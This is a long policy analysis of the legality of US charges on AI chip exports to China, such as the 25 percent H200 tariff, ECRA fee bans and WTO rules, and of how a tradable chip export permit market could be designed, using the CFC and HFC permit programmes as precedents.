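The government's best defence of the tariff is that it applies to imports. The duty is due when a chip arrives, whether or not the chip is later exported. The government refuses refunds on re-export, as it did with the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. Importers who use the chips in the United States also have to pay unless their use qualifies for an exemption.

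Dong replies that courts look at what a tax does in practice. In *Thames & Mersey* (1915), the Supreme Court rejected a stamp tax on insurance policies for export voyages, although it was not a tax on the goods themselves. The government requires the chips to stop in America on their way to China, so a tariff on them seems at least as closely tied to exporting as a tax on insurance policies. The tariff would be easier to defend if many ordinary American buyers paid it, but the exemptions make that unlikely.

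Testimony in Congress may add evidence about the tariff's purpose. Four lawmakers questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, under oath and behind closed doors on 2 December 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* quotes a statement in which Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Teter had warned the company there was no lawful way simply to hand over profits, and that the administration then devised the tariff as a workaround. Meeks also said that Trump had first asked for half of the profits from H200 sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*.

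This is one opponent's account of a private interview, and a transcript could show something different. If accurate, the account would help a challenger show that the government chose the import tariff to collect money it could not collect as an export fee. It would not settle the case, because a government may lawfully look for another way to do something after a lawyer rejects the first.

Two senior Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, had already called the scheme an apparent "unconstitutional export tax system". In a letter of 12 November, which the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published, they told the Commerce Department to preserve its records. They cannot compel testimony until January 2027, when their party takes control of Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval*.

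### Who could bring a case?

Nvidia has the simplest claim, because it would be asking for its own money back. The oil trader Trafigura sued for a refund after paying more than $4 million on about 50 million barrels. Nvidia might recover several hundred million dollars, but it also needs licences from the government it would be suing. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told Export Compliance Daily that he did not expect Nvidia or AMD to challenge a deal they had agreed to. Their agreement could not, however, give the government a power that the Constitution denies it.

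Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers and American customers whose chips cost more because Chinese buyers compete for them. She argues that the licences would not exist without the payments, so anyone the licences hurt can challenge the payments. But a court could strike down the charge and leave the licences in place. Huawei would then face the same competition from Nvidia as before, and an American customer would still be bidding against Alibaba. A plaintiff normally has to show that winning would reduce the injury, which would be hard for most of the companies on her list.

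States that tax Nvidia's profits might do better. If the charge lowers those profits by $600 million, a state that taxes a tenth of the company's income at 8 percent would lose $4.8 million in revenue. The government would reply that without the H200 deal there would have been no profits from China to tax. The state would have to answer that it objects to the charge but not the licence.

A case against the tariff would probably have to start in the Court of International Trade. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of a tariff case that two small companies brought in an ordinary federal court. Importers generally have two years to sue in the Court of International Trade, so Nvidia could wait until 2028, and perhaps until there is another president, before deciding whether to sue.

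### Auctions and processing fees under the same rules

An auctioned permit would face all three barriers. Suppose BIS sold rights to export 50,000 H200s at a winning price of $5,000 a chip. It would collect $250 million, a sum that would rise with the number of chips and be unrelated to the cost of running the auction. The payment would probably also count as a fee for an authorisation under ECRA as it stands.

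A defender could compare the auction to the sale of radio frequencies, where companies pay the government for a valuable right and nobody calls the price a tax, but here the government would be selling permission to export. If a court accepted that permission as a service, Congress could turn any export tax into a lawful fee by requiring a permit and charging for it. The Supreme Court has warned judges since *Pace* to watch for duties that Congress presents as fees.

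Permits that BIS gave away free would be much safer legally. If one company later sold its permits to another, the buyer would pay that company, so the government would have neither taxed an export nor charged for a licence. BIS would still need authority to create the permits, either from a new statute or from a convincing reading of ECRA. The government would also give up the revenue from an auction, and the companies that received the permits would keep that value instead.

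Among charges that the government collects itself, a cost-recovery fee has the best chance of being lawful. Congress would first have to repeal or amend ECRA's ban. A fixed fee per application would then resemble the tobacco stamp, as long as it stayed close to the cost of the review. It could probably be higher for complicated cases. If officials spent 2,000 hours on a large H200 application and each hour cost $150, the fee would be $300,000. Spread over 160,000 chips, about the average request in the House records, it would add less than $2 to each. Such a fee can pay for careful review, but it is much too small to affect how many chips anyone buys.

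Congress could also tax Nvidia's profits instead of its exports. In *Peck v. Lowe* (1918), the Supreme Court allowed a general income tax to reach profits from exporting because the tax did not fall on the goods. A general rise in company tax would be safe under that ruling, but it would have no effect on any particular sale. A tax that singled out profits from chips sold to China could affect those sales, but it would look much more like an export tax.

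### Can exporters pay for enforcement?

In 2023 Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, recommended that Congress change the law so that BIS could charge licence fees to support enforcement. This suggests that he thought existing law forbade such fees. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list the recommendation among the reforms in his report, which accused BIS of putting business ahead of security.

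Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Raja Krishnamoorthi, later proposed the opposite. Their *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act* (2025), H.R. 5955, would forbid the government to collect any payment that a company must make to receive or keep the benefit of an export licence. The Commerce Department would have 30 days to return whatever it had already collected. This wording is broader than ECRA's and would leave little room to argue that a payment on later sales is allowed because it is not a fee for considering the application. Another clause is meant to stop anyone from treating the bill as a sign that the existing charges were legal.

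The bill targets the revenue deals, but its wording would also cover McCaul's enforcement fee and even a modest processing charge. Its effect on the H200 tariff is less certain. Its sponsors introduced it in November 2025, two months before the tariff, and the government could argue that the duty is a condition of importing rather than of the licence. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law. If it lapses, its supporters could reintroduce it in a House where Meeks is in line to chair the committee that handled it.

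Even with Congress's permission, a fee that funds enforcement might fail under the Export Clause. In *Trafigura*, the exporters' money paid for things like pollution research and grants to universities. The lead opinion held that these benefited society in general and were not services to the exporter. Tracking down smugglers in Malaysia looks like the same kind of general benefit. Checking that Nvidia's own customer still has its licensed chips is closer to a service, because Nvidia could not get the licence without accepting such checks. The tobacco stamp also offers some support for charging for these checks, since it was meant partly to prevent fraud.

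The government made a broader argument in *Trafigura* that the oil tax was like an insurance premium, because companies that export more oil create more risk of spills and so should pay more. The same argument could apply to chips and the risk of smuggling, but the lead opinion found no need to consider the insurance comparison. *Trading in Ambiguity*, in Ecology Law Quarterly, criticises the ruling for making it harder to charge exporters for environmental harm at home when the goods are used abroad. Chip exports fit the same pattern, because the buyer uses the chip in China and the security harm falls on Americans.

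### Are export fees really unprecedented?

The US government has charged exporters fees before. Tobacco exporters bought stamps in the nineteenth century, and arms companies pay the State Department every year. Reinsch wrote that there is no precedent for charging an export fee, and TechTarget's *Trump fee for Nvidia, AMD China exports could face legal battle* called the 15 percent charge unprecedented, but both claims are wrong if they cover all fees.

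About 14,500 makers, exporters and brokers of military goods must register with the department. It proposed its first fee increase in 15 years, with three tiers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. New companies, and those that had not applied for a licence in the past year, would pay $3,000. Those with up to five approvals would pay $4,000, and those with more would pay an additional $1,100 for each approval above five. A company with 25 approvals would pay $26,000. Even if every registrant paid only the lowest fee, the department would raise $43.5 million a year.

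ECRA's fee ban doesn't apply to the fees that arms exporters pay, because arms exports fall under a different statute. These fees don't rise with the number or value of the weapons in a licence, which makes them easier to defend as user fees. They already help to pay for some oversight, because the office they fund also investigates violations and checks what foreign buyers do with the goods.

The claim is better supported if it means a share of sales revenue in return for a security licence. Kendler said that, as far as she knew, this had never been done. The harbour and oil charges rose with the value or volume of exports, but they applied to ordinary cargo. The courts also stopped the government from collecting them on exports, which makes them poor precedents for a lawful export charge.

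### What would BIS have to charge?

BIS processed roughly 38,000 licence applications in fiscal 2023, so its $450 million budget request comes to about $11,800 per application, not per licence granted.

| Who would pay | Number | Payment needed to raise $450 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied in 2023 | About 38,000 applications | $11,800 each |
| Only successful applicants in 2023 | About 32,000 approvals | $14,100 each |
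| Everyone who applied in 2025 | About 30,500 applications | $14,800 each |
| Buyers of the H200s and MI325Xs approved by May 2026 | 879,868 chips | $511 each |

A flat fee of $14,800 would take most of the value of a $20,000 shipment of laboratory equipment. An exporter applying to ship 160,000 H200s, worth about $4.8 billion at $30,000 each, would pay the same fee. Congress could set a lower fee to cover only the enforcement unit, which cost $87 million in fiscal 2025, or about $2,850 for each application that year.

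The fee of $511 per chip looks more sensible commercially, since it is less than 2 percent of the price, but it is much worse legally. It rises with the number of chips, and it would make AI chip companies pay for licensing firearms and everything else BIS controls. It would also be unreliable revenue. If the fee had been due on delivery, BIS could not have paid its staff once Nvidia stopped shipping.

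### An agency that lives on approvals

Harrell warned that revenue from licences gives agencies "perverse budgetary incentives" to approve sales that harm security. How serious this is depends on when the exporter pays and who keeps the money.

If BIS received $511 for each approved chip and nothing for a refusal, turning down one request for 160,000 chips would cost it about $82 million, or 18 percent of its budget. Even an honest director would have a strong reason to judge a doubtful sale acceptable if refusing it meant dismissing about a fifth of the staff.

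A fee due on filing would remove this temptation, because BIS would keep the same amount whether it approved or refused. But it could create a milder temptation to require licences for more kinds of goods, since that would bring in more fees, and exporters whose fees paid BIS's wages might expect quick and friendly treatment. Congress could reduce both problems by sending the fees to the Treasury and setting BIS's budget separately, but the fees would then no longer guarantee money for enforcement.

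The busiest arms exporters already pay the State Department an extra $1,100 for each approval and nothing extra for a refusal. In fiscal 2022 the department received about 22,500 applications and authorised nearly $154 billion of exports, or about $6.8 million per application. The extra fee is so small by comparison that it probably has little influence on officials. This arrangement would be dangerous if the fee were large enough to determine the budget.

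### What international trade law allows

The US Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports but lets it limit or ban them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, does nearly the opposite. Article XI forbids export restrictions, including quotas and export licences, "other than duties, taxes or other charges". In principle, a government may therefore tax chip exports but may not cap them.

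Other GATT rules still apply to a charge. Article I requires members to treat exports to all other members alike, so a charge only on chips exported to China would normally break it. Article VIII requires a fee for a service, such as processing a licence, to stay close to the cost of that service, much the same test as in *U.S. Shoe*. Calling the H200 charge an import tariff raises a separate problem, because the United States has promised other members not to charge duty on most computer chips.

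The United States would rely on the security exception in Article XXI, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This includes action on goods that supply a foreign military and action taken during an emergency in international relations. A ban on selling powerful chips to an army fits the exception fairly easily. A charge is harder to justify as a security measure, because a buyer who pays it still gets the chip. A government could answer that the charge reduces how many chips a rival can afford, but this would be true only if the rate were high enough to affect purchases.

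The United States maintains that each government decides for itself what its security requires. Panels of the World Trade Organization, which administers GATT, have disagreed. In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of the Section 232 steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States kept those rulings from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, and even if it won, an appeal could block the ruling in the same way. An American importer seeking a refund is therefore a greater threat to the 25 percent tariff than a WTO complaint.

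## Could permissions to export chips be capped and traded?

A permit market first requires a cap on exports. The US government has written several caps on chip exports and considered others, but none of them let anyone buy or sell the right to import a chip.

### Limits by country

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the most detailed caps. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, though the GAO noted that the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

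The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) set no national limit for eighteen favoured destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. From 2025 to 2027, every other country could receive licensed chips totalling 790 million TPP, the computing power of about 50,000 H200s. Officials would presume approval of applications until a country reached its limit, then refuse them. BIS could raise the limit by up to 100 percent for a government that gave the United States certain assurances.

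The national limits did not cover all exports. A data-centre company vetted by BIS could get its own allocation in each country where it was approved, starting at 633 million TPP and rising to 5.064 billion in 2027. The 2027 allocation equaled about 320,000 H200s, more than six times the national limit, and none of it counted against that limit. A buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H200s, under a licence exception for small orders. BIS planned to count only licensed chips, so these orders apparently fell outside the national limit too.

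Under the rule, India and Malta would have had the same limit of 790 million TPP. Malta would probably have left most of its limit unused. Trading would have let Indian companies buy the unused part, but the rule didn't provide for it. The rule also gave officials no method for dividing a country's limit among applicants, so in practice the earliest applicants would have used it up.

Letting countries trade permits with each other could weaken US diplomatic leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping a revised system of country tiers, partly so that the United States could use chips as leverage in deals with countries that might side with either Washington or Beijing. If the United Arab Emirates could buy Malta's share, it would have less reason to offer Washington anything. To preserve that leverage, a permit market would need a separate pool for each country, with trading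 only inside it.

In March 2026 officials also discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, with AMD's MI325 chips counting towards the total, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). By 11 May BIS had approved 150,000 for Tencent, so any limit they adopted did not apply to every company.

### A ratio instead of a number

Other proposals tie the cap to how much computing power China already has. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), John Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to keep China's total at or below 10 percent of America's, counting chips made in China as well as imports. BIS would approve or refuse licences according to how much the chips would add to China's total, using a yearly estimate from the intelligence agencies. Moolenaar also wanted exported chips to be only slightly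 better than the best that China could make in commercial quantities.

In AI Frontiers, Phillips-Robins and Tan preferred a ratio of about 8 or 9 to 1. They thought the half-volume limit in the January 2026 rule was too generous because it could allow as many as 2 million H200 sales. They also doubted that the intelligence agencies were suited to counting chips, and pointed out that an error in the yearly figure would wrongly allow or block a whole year's orders.

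They put the current ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, which is too uncertain to determine how many chips a given ratio would allow. If American data centres hold the equivalent of 15 million H200s, China would hold the equivalent of between 1.25 million and 1.67 million. The table shows how many more H200s China could import.

| Target ratio | If the ratio is now 12 to 1 | If the ratio is now 9 to 1 |
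|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 250,000 | None, since China is already over the limit |
| 9 to 1 | 417,000 | None |
| 8 to 1 | 625,000 | 208,000 |

Uncertainty about Huawei's output could by itself decide the outcome. The two published estimates for 2025 differ by 600,000 chips. If those chips were all Huawei's best model, they would have the processing power of about 450,000 H200s, more than the room left in most cells of the table.

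A ratio can still guide a permit system if officials convert it into a fixed number of permits in advance, because buyers need to know that a permit they have paid for will be valid when the chip ships. Issuing permits every quarter would limit the damage from a bad estimate, since officials could issue fewer the next quarter. They could not recall chips already delivered, so the first batch of permits should be small.

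### Permits for computing

The closest published trading schemes limit how companies use chips. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article by Christoph on the World Economic Forum's website, proposes a cap on the computing power used for high-stakes training runs. Developers would need permits for each run and could trade them. Independent evaluators would help set a multiplier on the number of permits each developer needs. For the same run, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits, while one with weaker safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150. Regulators would audit at random and raise the penalties for repeated violations.

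*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes limiting the electricity that companies use to run finished models for customers. The main aims are to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. Each company would receive free allowances based on how much computing it does and an energy-efficiency benchmark, and could sell or save any it did not use.

Their mathematical model is relevant to any permit system. It assumes that more computing improves a company's AI at a diminishing rate, which depends on a number k. If a unit of computing costs a to run, the company uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units. If it can also buy and sell permits at price b, it uses (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) units. When k is 1 and the permit price equals the running cost, use falls by about 29 percent. In the model, the number of free permits does not affect how much computing the company uses, because using a free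 permit means giving up the money from selling it. A chip buyer would have the same reason to use free permits sparingly, provided it could sell the rest.

However, the permit price is an input to the model and is not derived from a cap. The proposed allocation also grows when companies do more computing, so the total is not firmly fixed. An export policy that copied this rule would reward the buyers that imported the most chips.

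Neither scheme is an export control. A company could import any number of H200s without Christoph's permits or Bornstein and Bedi's allowances. It would need one of the permits only to use the chips for a high-stakes training run, and the allowances only to serve customers. An American developer that exported nothing might need both.

Two proposals deal more directly with exports but do not include trading. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes lowering the yearly limit on small orders and relaxing restrictions on chips with security features that make misuse or smuggling harder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines export controls and production quotas with a global register of chips, so that governments could stop dangerous training runs. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have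 published a full proposal for tradable chip export permits. The design below is therefore an analysis based on existing export rules and these related schemes.

### What a permit would cover

A permit could cover one chip or a fixed amount of computing power, measured in TPP. If each permit covered one chip, every buyer would choose the most powerful chip allowed. An MI325X, for example, has about a third more TPP than an H200. Permits measured in TPP would remove that incentive. BIS could issue them in lots of 1 million TPP, enough for 63 H200s. But TPP does not measure memory speed, so buyers would still prefer an H200 to an H100, which has the same TPP but slower memory.

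Counting TPP also lets officials include weaker chips. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that opposed the Diffusion Rule, pointed out that a buyer can match a few strong chips by adding more weak ones. The more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies ordered would need no permits under a cap that covered only today's controlled chips. Including them would make the cap more effective, but it would also require permits for a large trade that has so far been unrestricted.

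The permits should belong to the companies that will own the chips. If Nvidia held them, it could keep AMD out of the market by buying more than it needed. BIS would first screen each foreign buyer and limit how many permits it could hold, treating all companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer. The exporter would have to hand in the buyer's permits before shipping. Banks and traders could not hold permits, which would leave fewer parties to trade with but also fewer owners to investigate.

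BIS could auction the permits, but giving them away would be legally safer. Dividing free permits by past purchases would favor early and heavy buyers. Dividing them equally would give companies a reason to present themselves as several companies, which is another reason to count by ultimate parent. BIS could also require recipients of free permits to offer them in a common sale and then return the proceeds to them. This would produce a public price without the government collecting any money, though a court might still question why the government arranged the sale.

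Resale works only if it is fast. If each transfer took as long as getting an H200 licence, the buyer's needs would have changed before the permit arrived. BIS could automatically approve trades between screened buyers when neither exceeded its ceiling, and review larger trades within, say, ten working days. It would also need the power to suspend a buyer at once if intelligence linked that buyer to a weapons laboratory. This would lower the value of permits, but it would be unsafe to issue permits that officials couldn't cancel.

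A one-year expiry date would discourage buyers from stockpiling permits. Letting them save permits, as Bornstein and Bedi propose for electricity, would help when a data centre opens late. But it would also let buyers import several years' worth of chips at once, perhaps during a crisis. A short extension for chips already on order would solve the problem of delays with little risk of such bulk imports.

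The registry would record each permit and each chip bought under it. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers, and the registry could use the same fields. The permit would end when the chip shipped, but the chip's entry would remain. Transferring the chip to another owner would need new approval, because a company could otherwise follow every permit rule and then resell the chip.

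The penalty for shipping without a permit has to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a permit costs $7,000 and BIS detects one unpermitted chip in five, the fine must be above $35,000 per chip for cheating to lose money on average. American officials may be unable to collect that fine from a company in Shenzhen. They could still cancel its permits and bar it from getting more, which would hurt a company that planned to keep buying.

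### Two buyers and 20,000 chips

In an invented example, BIS has screened a cloud company and a carmaker and will let them import a total of 20,000 H200s. Each chip costs $30,000. The first chip is worth $20,000 more than that to the cloud company and $14,000 more to the carmaker. For each company, this extra value falls by $1,000 with every 1,000 chips it buys.

BIS gives the cloud company and the carmaker 10,000 permits each. The cloud company would value one more chip at $10,000 above its price, while the carmaker values its last chip at only $4,000 above its price, so both gain if the carmaker sells some permits. They stop trading after 3,000 permits, when both value one more chip at $7,000 above its price, which is also the permit price. The cloud company pays $21 million for permits worth $25.5 million to it, and the carmaker receives $21 million for permits that were worth $16.5 million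 to it. Each is $4.5 million better off, and the number of exported chips has not changed.

The table compares this with other ways to divide the same 20,000 chips. The last column shows how much the chips are worth to the two companies beyond the $30,000 per chip.

| How BIS divides the chips | Cloud company | Carmaker | Value above the chips' price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, or free permits with trading | 13,000 | 7,000 | $249 million |
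| Officials cut honest requests in proportion | 11,800 | 8,200 | $247 million |
| Equal shares without trading | 10,000 | 10,000 | $240 million |
| Officials cut requests after the carmaker asks for 40,000 | 6,700 | 13,300 | $209 million |
| First come, with the cloud company first | 20,000 | None | $200 million |
| First come, with the carmaker first | 6,000 | 14,000 | $200 million |

First-come allocation does badly because the company that files first takes chips it barely needs. Allocation by officials does almost as well as a market when the companies honestly state how many chips they want (here, 20,000 for the cloud company and 14,000 for the carmaker), but much worse when one of them exaggerates. The risk of exaggeration is therefore most of the case for trading. If officials could trust the requests, setting up a market would gain only about $2 million.

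An auction would divide the permits the same way trading would, but it would also raise $140 million for the government. If BIS gave the permits away, the two Chinese companies would keep that money. A member of Congress who dislikes selling H200s to Alibaba would probably dislike giving it free permits even more, and that opposition may be a greater obstacle to the safer legal route than anything in ECRA.

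### Americans first

The GAIN AI Act would have put American customers ahead of foreign ones. The Senate attached it to its annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. An exporter of advanced chips to China or another country of concern would have had to certify that American buyers had received first refusal, that it had no backlog of American orders and that it was not offering foreign buyers better terms. Moolenaar also asked in his letter for American buyers to have priority, and BIS's January 2026 rule includes a weaker version, a promise that exports will not delay American orders.

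Unlike a permit market, first refusal determines only whether a chip goes to an American or a foreign buyer, not which foreign buyer gets it. If an American company will pay the asking price, the chip stays in the United States even if a Chinese company has offered more. This makes sense if American computing power has benefits that the American buyer doesn't consider when deciding what to pay.

Priority alone, though, is a poor limit on exports. During a shortage, it would block almost all exports to China, even of chips that would do little harm there. In a glut, it would allow unlimited exports once American orders were filled, though the chips would be just as useful to a foreign army. The number exported would depend on the American market rather than on the danger, which depends on what China already has and what it would do with more. BIS could combine priority with permits by requiring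 exporters to fill American orders before they use their permits.

### Would anyone pay for a permit?

The example has so far kept the chip's price at $30,000, but Nvidia has few rivals and could raise it. At $37,000 the cloud company would still want 13,000 chips and the carmaker 7,000, for a total of 20,000, which is the number BIS allows. Nobody would pay anything for a permit, and the $140 million that an auction would have raised would go to Nvidia. Exports would stay at 20,000, so security would be no worse. But the government would lose the revenue, and officials could no longer learn from the permit price how much buyers wanted the chips.

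If the same TPP permits covered AMD's chips, competition would limit how much Nvidia could charge permit holders. BIS could also require exporters to charge permit holders no more than they charge American customers. Officials would then have to watch for inflated charges on software, servers and support, the kind of detailed supervision that a permit market is supposed to avoid.

China can also make permits nearly worthless by limiting imports. By May 2026 BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but Chinese officials later talked of admitting perhaps fewer than 200,000. If BIS had issued 880,000 tradable permits, more than three-quarters would have been useless, and their price would have fallen close to zero. A company with American permits but no Chinese import permission would have had to sell them cheaply to a company that had it. Permits therefore have a meaningful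 price only if the American cap is lower than the Chinese one, and in 2026 it was higher.

### Hoarders and state money

A large cloud company might buy permits just to keep chips from its competitors. Expiry dates make this expensive to repeat, and ownership ceilings limit how many permits one company can hold. Tying permits to purchase orders would also help. Under the Diffusion Rule, applicants had to submit a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the order covered. With tradable permits, BIS could similarly cancel any that had no matching order after six months.

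Hoarding may not worry an American official concerned with security, because a permit that expires unused means fewer chips in China. It hurts smaller Chinese companies, and Nvidia, which loses sales. Hoarding becomes a security problem if the hoarder later uses all its permits at once, so the case for short expiry dates is stronger than the case for policing unused permits.

The market would also have few participants. Only 21 applications accounted for the nearly 880,000 chips approved by May. In the two-company example, the carmaker could hold out for more than $7,000 because the cloud company has nobody else to buy from. A regular common sale with sealed bids would help, but a few large bidders can still learn to avoid competing with each other.

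Moolenaar's letter claims that China is willing to pay far above market value for strategic technologies. Suppose a state-backed data centre also passes screening in our example, and has enough government money to outbid anyone for permits for 5,000 chips. That leaves 15,000 chips for the other two companies, and the permit price rises from $7,000 to $9,500. The cloud company cuts its purchase to 10,500 chips and the carmaker to 4,500. The data centre wins its permits because it has the largest subsidy, not necessarily because it would create the most value with the chips.

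BIS could exclude state-owned companies or give them low ceilings, but it could not easily tell whether an ordinary company was bidding with a government grant. If the chips do the same harm wherever they go, subsidised bidding only makes the allocation less efficient, because the cap still holds. Subsidies become dangerous when Beijing gives them to the buyers most useful to its armed forces.

### When permits reach riskier users

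In the example, moving 3,000 chips from the carmaker to the cloud company gains $9 million, or $3,000 per chip. If each chip does more than $3,000 of extra harm at the cloud company, the trade makes things worse, even though both companies profit and total exports stay within the cap. Cloud companies rent computing power to many customers, so a difference that large is easy to imagine. The $3,000 gain is small compared with the $500,000 of harm from a single chip in the earlier example of a military laboratory.

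Christoph's multipliers could partly solve this problem. If the cloud company had to hand in one and a half permits for each chip, it would end up with about 8,900 chips and the carmaker with 6,600. Total exports would fall to about 15,500, and the cloud company would make most of the cut. Officials would have to estimate how much riskier one buyer was than another, though a rough ranking might be enough to set two or three rates. A high multiplier should never replace a refusal, because a rich military buyer would buy the extra permits.

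The user of a chip can also change without any permit being traded. A screened data centre might import chips for its own work and rent them out a year later. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 deals with part of this problem because it also applies to chips already installed, as the National Law Review notes. The rule applies to data centres outside the United States and would cover a Chinese company's large-scale use of a permitted cluster in Malaysia. It would not show BIS which customer of an approved Chinese cloud company was using which chip. For that, the permit would have to include conditions on customers, and somebody would have to check that they were met.

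### What counts against the cap?

ITIF objected to country caps partly because an exporter could hardly know whether its next sale would exceed the cap. BIS would have to review every sale and keep a running total. It planned to do roughly that under the Diffusion Rule, by requiring each application to state the total TPP and announcing online when a country reached its limit. Permits handle this better because BIS issues only as many as the cap allows, so an exporter needs to check only that the buyer has enough of them.

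Counting chips that arrive without permits is much harder. For companies with their own allocations, the Diffusion Rule subtracted chips that had been lost, damaged, relocated or resold. A company could therefore have reported a diverted chip as lost and imported another in its place. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes verified decommissioning for chips that owners declare broken or obsolete, along with tamper-evident cameras in data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could begin within about a year. It separates checks on whether a chip is still where it should be from checks on who is using it and what for. A permit registry would mainly need the location checks, while the risk multipliers and customer conditions would also need the checks on users and uses.

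If the cap is meant to limit China's total computing power, officials would also have to subtract smuggled chips before issuing permits. If the target were 200,000 chips a year and estimates of smuggling ranged from 50,000 to 150,000, BIS could justify issuing anywhere from 50,000 to 150,000 permits. Lawful buyers would get one fewer permit for each smuggled chip that officials knew about. They would share an interest in exposing smugglers, but a weak one, because a company that reported a smuggler would bear all the trouble of doing so and regain only a small part of the permits.

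## What do other quota, permit and price systems show?

Nobody has run a market in chip export permits, so evidence on how one would work comes from other goods. Governments have limited trade in refrigerants, clothing, rare earths, oil and ivory with quotas, taxes, price ceilings and one-off legal sales. Each system differs from chip controls in an important way, and people evaded, or were accused of evading, all of them.

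### Permits and a tax on CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and car air conditioners. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave producers and importers free annual permits based on their past market shares and let them trade the permits.

The EPA's permits for ozone-depleting chemicals were cheap to run. *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Hammitt 2009) reports an EPA estimate that separate rules for each use of the chemicals would have needed 32 officials and cost companies $300 million a year in paperwork. The permit system needed four officials and cost companies $2.4 million. A chip permit market would save much less, because the EPA's alternative was to regulate thousands of users, whereas BIS deals with a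 few large chip exporters. The EPA could also ignore who bought the chemicals, because a kilogram of CFC does the same damage whoever releases it.

Congress added a tax in 1990, partly to recover the windfall that free permits gave their holders. The tax per pound was a base rate multiplied by a factor for how much ozone the chemical destroys. The base rate began at $1.37, reached $5.35 in 1995 and then rose by 45 cents a year (Pasfield and Paeffgen 2013, *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax*). A tax smaller than the market value of a permit mostly takes money from permit holders and leaves sales unchanged, while a larger tax pushes sales below the cap. Hoerner, in *Tax Tools for Protecting the Atmosphere*, concludes that the tax helped to cut production well below the treaty's limit, which suggests that for a time the tax was a tighter limit than the cap.

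Together the cap and the tax made smuggling very profitable. CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the American black market, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling*. The tax was then about $6 a pound, so it accounted for roughly a third to a half of the difference. Most of the rest probably came from scarcity, so a cap without the tax would still have left an incentive to smuggle.

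Estimates of CFC smuggling into the United States varied widely. The Roanoke Times' *CFCs Exported Legally, but Smuggled In* (1995) reports a private group's estimate of up to 22,000 tons a year, a third of American sales. Officials later estimated 10,000 tons in a single year, and had by then confiscated 750 tons in total.

The government missed much of this trade at first because two agencies each had only part of the information. According to Pasfield and Paeffgen, the EPA carefully checked companies that held permits but was largely unaware that companies without permits were importing CFCs. The customs service knew who was importing them but didn't know about the phase-out. One Florida trader filed 34 false customs documents claiming that almost 4,000 tons of CFCs passing through the country had left it.

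Welch (2017), in *HFC Smuggling*, finds that the United States eventually largely defeated this black market, but that the delay further damaged the ozone layer. Falling demand also helped the government, as car makers switched to other refrigerants and old equipment wore out. Demand for computing power is unlikely to fall in the same way.

### A second American cap, with current figures

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. Congress ordered an 85 percent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036, and the EPA again issues free, tradable allowances. The agency says it signed the notice of the 2027 allocations on 1 October 2026.

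EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026) compares HFC consumption with the cap. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, in millions of tonnes weighted by warming effect. The 2025 consumption figure is preliminary.

| Year | Cap | Consumption | Share of allowances traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 273.5 | 255.4 | 6.7% |
| 2023 | 273.5 | 255.3 | 6.5% |
| 2024 | 181.5 | 171.8 | 8.2% |
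| 2025 | 181.5 | 170.1 | 12.0% |

Reported consumption has stayed 5 to 7 percent below the cap, even after the cap fell by a third. Trading grew slowly. In 2022 and 2023 the EPA barred new entrants from selling their allowances, and other holders may have feared that selling would reduce their future allocations. A chip permit market could start just as slowly, especially if buyers expected officials to take the sale of a permit as evidence that the company had never needed it.

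Companies also stocked up before the cap began. HFC supply to the American market rose from 309 million tonnes in 2020 to 461 million in 2021, the last year without a cap. At the end of 2025 companies still held 278.5 million tonnes, more than a year and a half of consumption. Chinese companies would have the same reason to buy early if BIS announced a chip cap in advance, and the chips would remain useful for years.

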